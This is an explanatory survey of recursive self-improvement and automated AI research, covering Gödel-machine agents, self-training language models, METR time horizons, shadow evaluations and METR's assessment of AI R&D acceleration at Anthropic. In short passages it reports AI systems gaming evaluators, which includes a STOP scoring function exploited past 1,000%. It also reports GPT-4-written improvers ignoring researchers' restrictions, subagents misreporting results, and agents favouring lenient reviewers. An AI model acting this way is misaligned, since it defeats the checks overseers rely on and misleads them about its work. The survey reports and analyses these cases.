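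### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high scores, but a high-scoring agent may be a poor starting point for further changes. Its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore evaluates an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. If one agent scores 45% and its descendants average 40%, while another scores 38% and its descendants average 50%, it would tend to build on the second agent's branch.

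*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, a system could reproduce the behaviour of a Gödel machine if it knew the true value of this measure. In practice, most of an agent's possible descendants don't exist yet, so the system has to estimate the measure from the few that do.

The Mendel Gödel Machine also compares how agents from two branches handled the same task and uses the comparison to guide the next edit (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*). *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy on the 60 tasks used in the search from 50.8% to 93.2%. On two sets of tasks outside the search, the gains were 10.0 and 13.3 points. In the same experiment, a scaffold evolved with the Huxley method scored 3.4 points lower than the original on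 one of those sets.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators as well as its agents. It checks each new evaluator against a fixed reference, such as human labels, to keep the evaluators from drifting. Its proof-writing agent seemed to beat a human-designed one, but the system had developed one of the graders itself. Without that grader, the evolved agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed agent scored 4.08.

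### AlphaZero and the limits of a game

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is a clear example of a closed loop that changes a system's weights. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network estimates who is winning and which moves are promising. A search uses these estimates to examine possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates more closely match the search's choices and the games' final results. The improved network makes later searches better, and they produce better moves for further training.

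This works because training can store the benefit of a long search in the network. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) mentions another example, a network that plays strong chess without looking ahead because it learned from the values a chess engine's search gave to moves.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training, but improved little in the remaining five. This levelling off is expected. As the network improves, the search corrects fewer of its guesses, so the network has less to learn from each game. Strong players also draw more often in chess, and a draw gives little information about which moves were better. A network of fixed size can store only a limited amount, and perfect play is an upper limit for any player.

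People wrote AlphaZero's search and learning rule, and neither changed during training. Getting better at chess did not help AlphaZero design a better learning rule, so the loop, though powerful within the game, could not continue outside it.

### Language models that train on their own work

In STaR (2022), a language model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers, then trains on the reasoning that led to a correct answer. When it gets a question wrong, it is given the answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. This teaches models to solve harder problems, but people must supply the questions and answers, and the model can still train on faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

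Absolute Zero (2025) removes the need for questions written by humans. One model invents small programming tasks and also tries to solve them, while an ordinary program runs the code to check the answers. The model gets a reward for inventing a task only if it solves that task in some attempts but not all. For example, if it succeeds in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75. The tasks can therefore become harder as the model improves, but they are limited to problems that running code can check.

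Self-rewarding models (2024) can work on a wider range of tasks because they grade their own answers and train to produce more like the best ones. Their grading may improve along with their answers, but their mistakes may also become more convincing. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge went from accepting 72% of answers to accepting 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. Shared errors like these probably also explain why the generation-verification gap shrinks.

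SEAL (2025) goes further by having the model write its own training material. For example, after reading a passage, the model might list facts that follow from it. The system trains the model on this list, then tests it. Zhou and colleagues explain that the updated model's performance serves as the reward, so the model learns to write training material that improves its performance. SEAL therefore comes closer than STaR to improving its own ability to improve, but the reward measures how well the updated model does its tasks, not how well it writes the next update.

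### Shrinking gains and weak evaluators

Many self-improvement loops slow down within a few rounds. ECG-RSI, a system that revises how it produces training data for reading heart recordings, gained 13.07 points on seven outside tests in its first round, then 3.01, then 0.38. If each later gain were an eighth of the one before, the total gain would stay below 16.6 points. Other systems got worse. Chen and colleagues report that DataFoundry performed best after two rounds, and that a third cut its score on financial tasks from 66.1 to 58.3.

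A rising score during the search can hide such a slowdown. In ECG-RSI, the error rate on the cases that guided the search fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over the three rounds, even though results on three of the outside tests got worse in the last round. In a robotics experiment, new skills repeatedly passed their tests over 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the task they were meant for.

Sometimes a search finds a weakness in the evaluator instead of a better solution, as happened with EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic. One early scoring function in the STOP experiments scored a program's accuracy at more than 1,000%. A small share of the improvers GPT-4 wrote also ignored restrictions the researchers had set.

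Luck can also inflate a score. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens if a search tries 99 changes that make no real difference and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are random and independent, on average the search will accept about four changes and the final score will exceed the first by about 2.5 times the typical error. Testing the final system on fresh tasks removes this inflation.

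### The same-budget test

Even a real gain on fresh tasks doesn't show that a system has become better at improving, since a fixed improver can keep producing better programs. The feedback claim needs a different comparison:

1. Make two identical copies of a starting system.
2. Let the original improver work on one copy and the later improver on the other.
3. Give both the same budget, such as the same amount of computing.
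4. Compare the resulting systems on tasks that neither improver used.

Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. The starting systems must be identical because some systems are easier to improve than others. If a later improver makes larger gains than the original did, it may just have started from code with more obvious faults. Equal starting scores are not enough, since two programs that both score zero may need very different repairs.

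Comparing the Darwin Gödel Machine with its version without self-modification tests whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. The two versions soon had different archives, so their improvers were no longer working on the same agents. A direct test of whether the final agent is a better improver would have the original agent and the best final one edit copies of the same agent's code with equal budgets.

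Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, published up to October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 ran the swap test with matched budgets. Only 22% of the 90 studies repeated the full loop and checked the results properly. A language model did much of the initial classification, and a human check suggested that it had been too generous in some respects. The count of four is more reliable because an independent coder reassessed these comparisons.

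Three of the four tests favoured the later improver. In one of them, MetaRSI's updated improver added 7.2 points to a system, while its original improver added 4.9 to an identical copy. STOP's results were mixed because they depended on the language model. AIDE², a separate study that did not claim a better improver, ran an AI-discovered research agent and a human-designed one as improvers three times each from the same start. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782 respectively, and its researchers called the result inconclusive. Some direct evidence therefore shows that systems can become better improvers, but it comes from very few experiments, and positive results may be more likely to be published.

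A better improver may still make slower progress if the remaining improvements are harder to find. MetaRSI's updated improver gained about 1.5 times as much as the original from the same starting point. If further gains on the updated system were twice as hard to find, its next gain would be about three-quarters as large as the previous one.

Sunehag proposes a criterion that accounts for this rising difficulty. Each system tries to improve on itself, and the successor must make a comparable improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources. Self-improvement is recursive only if this continues from one generation to the next. A system that passes the swap test could fail this stricter test. Researchers would have to decide which improvements are comparable, and the answer may depend on how they measure capability.

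Sunehag counts human and machine work separately. Suppose that one improvement takes 400 researcher-hours and 10,000 chip-hours, and the next takes 100 and 20,000. If a company can supply 400 researcher-hours and 40,000 chip-hours a week, and both kinds of work can proceed at once, the first improvement takes a week and the second takes half a week, even though the second needs twice as much computing. If the same changes happened again, the third improvement would need 25 researcher-hours and 40,000 chip-hours, and would take a week.

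## Tests of whether AI can do AI research on its own

In the self-improvement experiments, people chose the tasks and evaluators and decided whether the results were worthwhile. The loop could run without people only if AI could choose a question, run experiments, judge the results and notice when an idea has failed. Some researchers test these abilities with tasks that a program can score. Others give an AI system an open research question and have people judge what it produces.

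### Tasks with a score

Early tests covered parts of AI research. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, so an AI system's entries can be ranked against those of people. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that most human experts can make some progress on a problem in eight hours. PaperBench tests whether AI can replicate published AI research.

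A benchmark is of little use once models get almost everything right, and scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon to get round this. It puts all tasks on one scale, the time they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

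1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent (a model with its scaffold) attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%.

A simple curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1/(1 + t/h),

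where t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. With a horizon of eight hours, the agent would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. METR also adjusts how steeply the curve falls to suit each model.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for eight hours. The agent's chance of success also varies among eight-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

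METR (2026) reports that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By early 2026, METR had few tasks difficult enough to test the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, so estimates of these models' horizons became very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

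METR then added longer tasks. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a person, on new tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This is strong evidence that AI can do a large part of the work of AI research once someone has specified it precisely.

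### How far the scores carry over to real work

METR's tasks are more precise than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary tasks. A program can score all of METR's tasks, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR's *Notes* also reports that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. Witkin's conclusion that the time-horizon graph gives almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers goes too far, because specifying and checking a task can take much less work than doing it. But the differences METR lists are a good reason not to read a horizon of 27 hours as three days of a researcher's job.

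AI companies have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. So agents still failed at more than half of these tasks weeks before METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

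*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Naam puts that length at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks and nine minutes for Google's, and calculates that estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled workers who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would still leave gaps of about three- and fourfold, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

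### AI-written papers and peer review

An open-ended test needs a human judge, and scientific conferences already judge research through peer review. The Japanese company Sakana AI used peer review to test the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its second version explores many lines of experiment in a branching search and does not start from human-written code for the topic. In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers by this version to a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference, where the reviewers did not know who had written them. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

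The paper shows that AI could produce work that passed for acceptable workshop research, but workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference. The company Intology later reported that its system, Zochi, had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Peer review is also noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. This noise matters more when papers are cheap to produce. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana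 disclosed all three of its submissions, so its result does not have this problem, but one acceptance in three is very little data.

### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test called a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent cannot find the answer on the web, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

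The tests used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether changes to a language model's weights can split its personality into traits that can be measured and adjusted separately. The other was about how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data make the model less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

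The test worked as follows:

1. The papers' authors wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped to set the budgets.
2. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received $3,000 of API credits, which pay for use of the language model. It also had a budget for GPUs, a virtual computer and full access to the web.
3. The agent had six days to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS. The original limit was five, but both agents finished with papers that their own reviews rated too weak, so the researchers added a day.
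4. The agent could get criticism from a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.
5. The authors graded the papers as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6.

People otherwise intervened only to fix a fault in the scaffold and to ask for a more readable draft. The authors firmly rejected both papers.

| | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
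|---|---|---|
| Overall grade out of 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of API credits used | just over a third | about 40% |
| Early exploration | ended after 5 hours, with 42 planned | ruled out all six approaches within 14 hours |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the authors' paper | 52 | 69 |

The agents began well, with hypotheses that resembled the original researchers' early ideas, but they tested these on small sets of artificial or hand-picked examples and gave up on them too quickly. For example, after a few signals from inside TabPFN failed to provide a good alarm, the agent wrote a paper arguing that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

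Criticism did little to change the agents' course. The reviewing subagent never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, even though they had enough time and money to start again. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

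If AI reviewers can recognise bad research, companies could use their verdicts to train models to do better research. This would extend the kind of training that works for mathematics to research without a checkable answer. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. A simple control would be to check whether the reviewer accepts strong papers, such as those by the original authors, when they are mixed in.

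The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The researchers found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

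Kirgis and colleagues also tried AI-assisted self-improvement on a small scale. After some pilot runs, they asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to rewrite the scaffold to prevent the same failures. It made broad changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems. This was a weak test of what the best AI could do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research.

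### How much two rejected papers can show

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed at research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. These biases could have lowered the grades, but they do not explain why the agents stopped with most of their credits unspent. The requirement to produce a paper may explain some of the weak conclusions, since an agent could not report that it had failed instead.

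Six days is also much less time than the authors spent. The agents left so much of their budget unused that more time would probably not have helped by itself, but better models might have. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and wrote much worse papers.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a real data set for its tests, whereas the earlier one had relied mainly on artificial changes to data. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly testing hypotheses, and had little left to develop its best one. It again failed to make a new contribution, so the weakness was not limited to one model or scaffold.

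More capable models have appeared since. In a test of judgement included in its November report, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Presumably, a design could pass this bar without being useful to METR. These results support the finding that judgement lags behind engineering, but also suggest that the shadow evaluations may already understate what the best models can do.

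### From autonomy to speed

Success on a scored task shows that AI can carry out research after people have chosen the goal and the evaluator. The shadow evaluations test more of what autonomy requires, because the agent must choose its own experiments and decide whether the results answer the question. But people supplied the question, and an AI running a research programme would also have to decide which questions were worth years of work.

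Companies may not need that much autonomy to make rapid progress. If most gains in AI come from improving on known measures, such as training speed, agents could contribute a great deal while still writing poor papers. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much AI development at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If it depends heavily on new ideas about what to measure or build, companies would still need people involved while agents fail in these ways.

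Neither kind of test measures how much AI speeds up research. An agent that cannot finish a project alone can still save time. If engineering takes up half of a project and AI does the engineering ten times faster, the project goes about 1.8 times as fast, even with people making every decision. An agent that could work alone might add little speed if its experiments had to wait for scarce computers, and it might also cost too much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison, based on a contest to train a small language model quickly, in which people became cheaper than agents for larger improvements.

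## Observed effects on the pace of discovery and of AI development

If AI already speeds up research, discoveries should be coming more often than before. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looks for such a change in 22 series of public data up to August 2026. It mainly tests whether the slope of each series changed around January 2026, which avoids having to decide how much credit an AI deserves for a particular result. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some errors probably remain.

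### Security flaws, theorems and speed records

The sharpest rise was in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts data) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
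| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI accounts for much of the rise in the first two projects. Few of the Firefox and Microsoft flaws are credited to AI, so either the finders did not mention using it or people searched harder for other reasons.

The counts also overstate how much has changed for users. Of the 15 AI-linked flaws in cURL, 12 had a low severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck found that disclosures were 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while flaws with known attacks rose by only 10%. But attackers often take months to use a new flaw, so the gap between these two increases may shrink.

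In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July, up from 377 in January, but not every paper reports a discovery. Lists of open problems are a better guide because mathematicians chose the problems in advance. In 2026, AI helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's list of problems for the 21st century, and one and a half problems from Ben Green's list of 100. Mathematicians had solved just under two of Green's problems a year between 2019 and 2025.

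The autumn's discoveries made this part of the study out of date. METR counted six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open, including the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on Smale's list and David Hilbert's 1900 list. One more proof is not enough to establish a rate, but METR's summary that mathematics has accelerated "somewhat" now looks too cautious.

METR found no clear acceleration in seven series on optimisation, the kind of discovery closest to AI research. In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on the same hardware. Records hardly improved from January to August 2025 but have improved regularly since then. AI is credited in five of the improvements, which together make up a fairly small share of the progress. Some contestants may also have used AI without saying so.

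In a similar contest, CIFAR-10, contestants train a network to recognise small images with 94% accuracy. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not unusually large for this contest. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of recent acceleration. A language model is credited in only one accepted change to Stockfish, and that change made the program 0.6% faster. The other four series cover data compression, two measures of progress in mixed-integer programming (a method used for problems such as scheduling) and the exponent for matrix multiplication. None of them contains an acknowledged AI contribution.

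The autumn's new algorithms for 3SUM, 3-SAT and the Fourier transform, which are not part of any of these seven series, are good evidence that AI has sped up theoretical research on algorithms. They do not change METR's finding about practical optimisation.

METR suggests four possible reasons for the differences between fields. People may have spent far more on looking for vulnerabilities than on other kinds of discovery. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of free use of one of its models for that search. Language models may also be better at some kinds of discovery than others. Companies may keep some discoveries secret. In some fields, the data may be too poor to show a change.

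Secrecy matters most for the feedback claim, because a company that finds a faster way to train its models has good reason not to publish it. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 may also leave contestants with weaker tools than the company's own staff. Both would make AI's contribution to AI research look smaller in the public contests than it is. A simpler possibility is that old software contains many flaws that nobody had looked for, while people have already removed most of the waste from nanoGPT and Stockfish.

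### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how its staff use AI. Its essay *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark, who wrote the essay, say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware notes that these figures are unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

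A test that Anthropic gives each new model shows a much larger change. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

AI contributed far less to nanoGPT than the 52-fold gain on a similar task would suggest, probably because contestants had spent years improving nanoGPT. Favaro and Clark warn that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the figure of 52, which does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

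Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project. Its researchers found 129 moments when a person working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, then showed several models only what had happened up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better next step. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

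The models had an advantage because Anthropic had picked moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So the test supports the claim that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than that of Anthropic's researchers. This result fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents ran experiments competently but gave up on good ideas too early.

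In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

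Anthropic has since tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. Its index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, on which AI "leads" work if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction under human supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, which would include identifying the problem and deploying the solution.

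To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One copy of Claude investigated how staff had carried out each kind of task, and another rated its level of automation. Because Claude was rating its own role in the work, any bias in its judgement would carry over to the index.

The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly AI's share of the work grew. Suppose a person does 60% of the work on each of 100 similar tasks, and this share falls by five percentage points a month. If AI "leads" once the person does less than a third, the index stays at 0% for five months and jumps to 100% in the sixth. Real tasks differ, so the change would be more gradual, but the index could still rise much faster than AI's share of the work.

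Supervised work of this kind is still far from full automation. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND surveyed the evidence in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) and found that no AI system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found that leading AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research is automated or how many improvements come from ideas generated by AI.

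### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the feedback claim at full scale comes from METR, an outside organization that had access to Anthropic's private data. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and it published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

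In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what its staff could examine. The list includes test scores of unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, surveys, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that agents had done alone. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

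METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A simple index of this kind gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and chooses these numbers so that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

is as close as possible to each model's actual score. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, one that is a point higher should score 73%, and one that is two points higher should score 88%. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two took mostly different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

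Analysts look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. For Anthropic's models before and after October 2025, METR found a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means that scores rose nearly twice as fast after that date.

Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. From all the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

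METR tried other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and almost every version gave a figure near two, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

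The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam argued in April that Mythos had taken Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them, and that the field as a whole had not accelerated. If Anthropic was partly catching up, some of its progress may have been easier than progress at the frontier. METR accepts this possibility but suggests that Anthropic may instead have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did.

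These objections concern the test scores, the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers cannot check this, but METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration and had seen much more of the evidence than the critics.

### How much of the doubling is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR thinks they do not explain why it lasted. The timing suggests that AI was a cause, since the acceleration began in about October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. Researchers also told METR that Claude had changed how they worked. One described finding very promising directions because people could give Claude ten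 ideas at once and see which succeeded.

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI would be adding 0.8 times the old pace and other causes 0.2 times. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI would be adding 0.24 times the old pace. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

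Anthropic's account of Mythos supports the second point. In April 2026, after interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research. AI could still have become the main cause later in the year, as newer models took on more of the work. Epoch AI also found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of another human discovery, reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering.

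Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and its agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any private information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that their absence made METR's work harder to check.

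The cuts do not seem to have made the report more flattering to Anthropic. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, including that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. The risk report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, and Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring if it reached that level. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market launch that it has passed that threshold.

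The index mostly covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so the acceleration may be weaker in other kinds of work. Naam finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's chart suggests. But the index may also miss some progress. METR notes that it shows little acceleration in mathematics, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

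### Why staff estimates are so much higher

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains from AI than METR does. In a March 2026 survey of 130 people from its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the company's strongest internal model put the figure at around 12 in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

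The second reason could explain the whole gap between the two estimates, so both could be right. Suppose staff do 55% of the company's work 12 times faster, while the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs to finish, takes as long as before. By the formula for bottlenecks, the work as a whole then goes 1/(0.45 + 0.55/12), or about 2, times as fast.

Anthropic has already run into such a bottleneck. As Claude wrote more code, people could not review it fast enough, so the company added an automatic reviewer. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that using it on every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Staff also had many more ideas for tools and projects than time to pursue them.

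Evidence also suggests that people are bad at judging their own speed. In a trial in early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer.

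This trial is good evidence that estimates of uplift can be wrong about whether there is any uplift at all, but it is poor evidence about today's AI. METR repeated it with newer tools and estimated in a February 2026 update that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Neither result is clearly different from no effect. Both probably understate the time saved, because many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others from taking part. Trials like this become less reliable as AI becomes more useful, because it gets harder to find people who will work without it.

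People who report a productivity gain may also mean different things by it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, strictly defines a fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy if it had no AI at all but its staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

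Measuring AI's output by the time a person would have needed to produce it could greatly overstate its value. Favaro and Clark report that Claude made more than 800 fixes for one kind of software error, which an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on them. If the fixes were worth only a week of an engineer's time to the company, counting them as four years of output would overstate their value by a factor of about 200.

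METR recommends that companies improve their surveys by defining exactly what they want to estimate and by asking managers or people who study productivity instead of individual researchers. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

### From more code to more research

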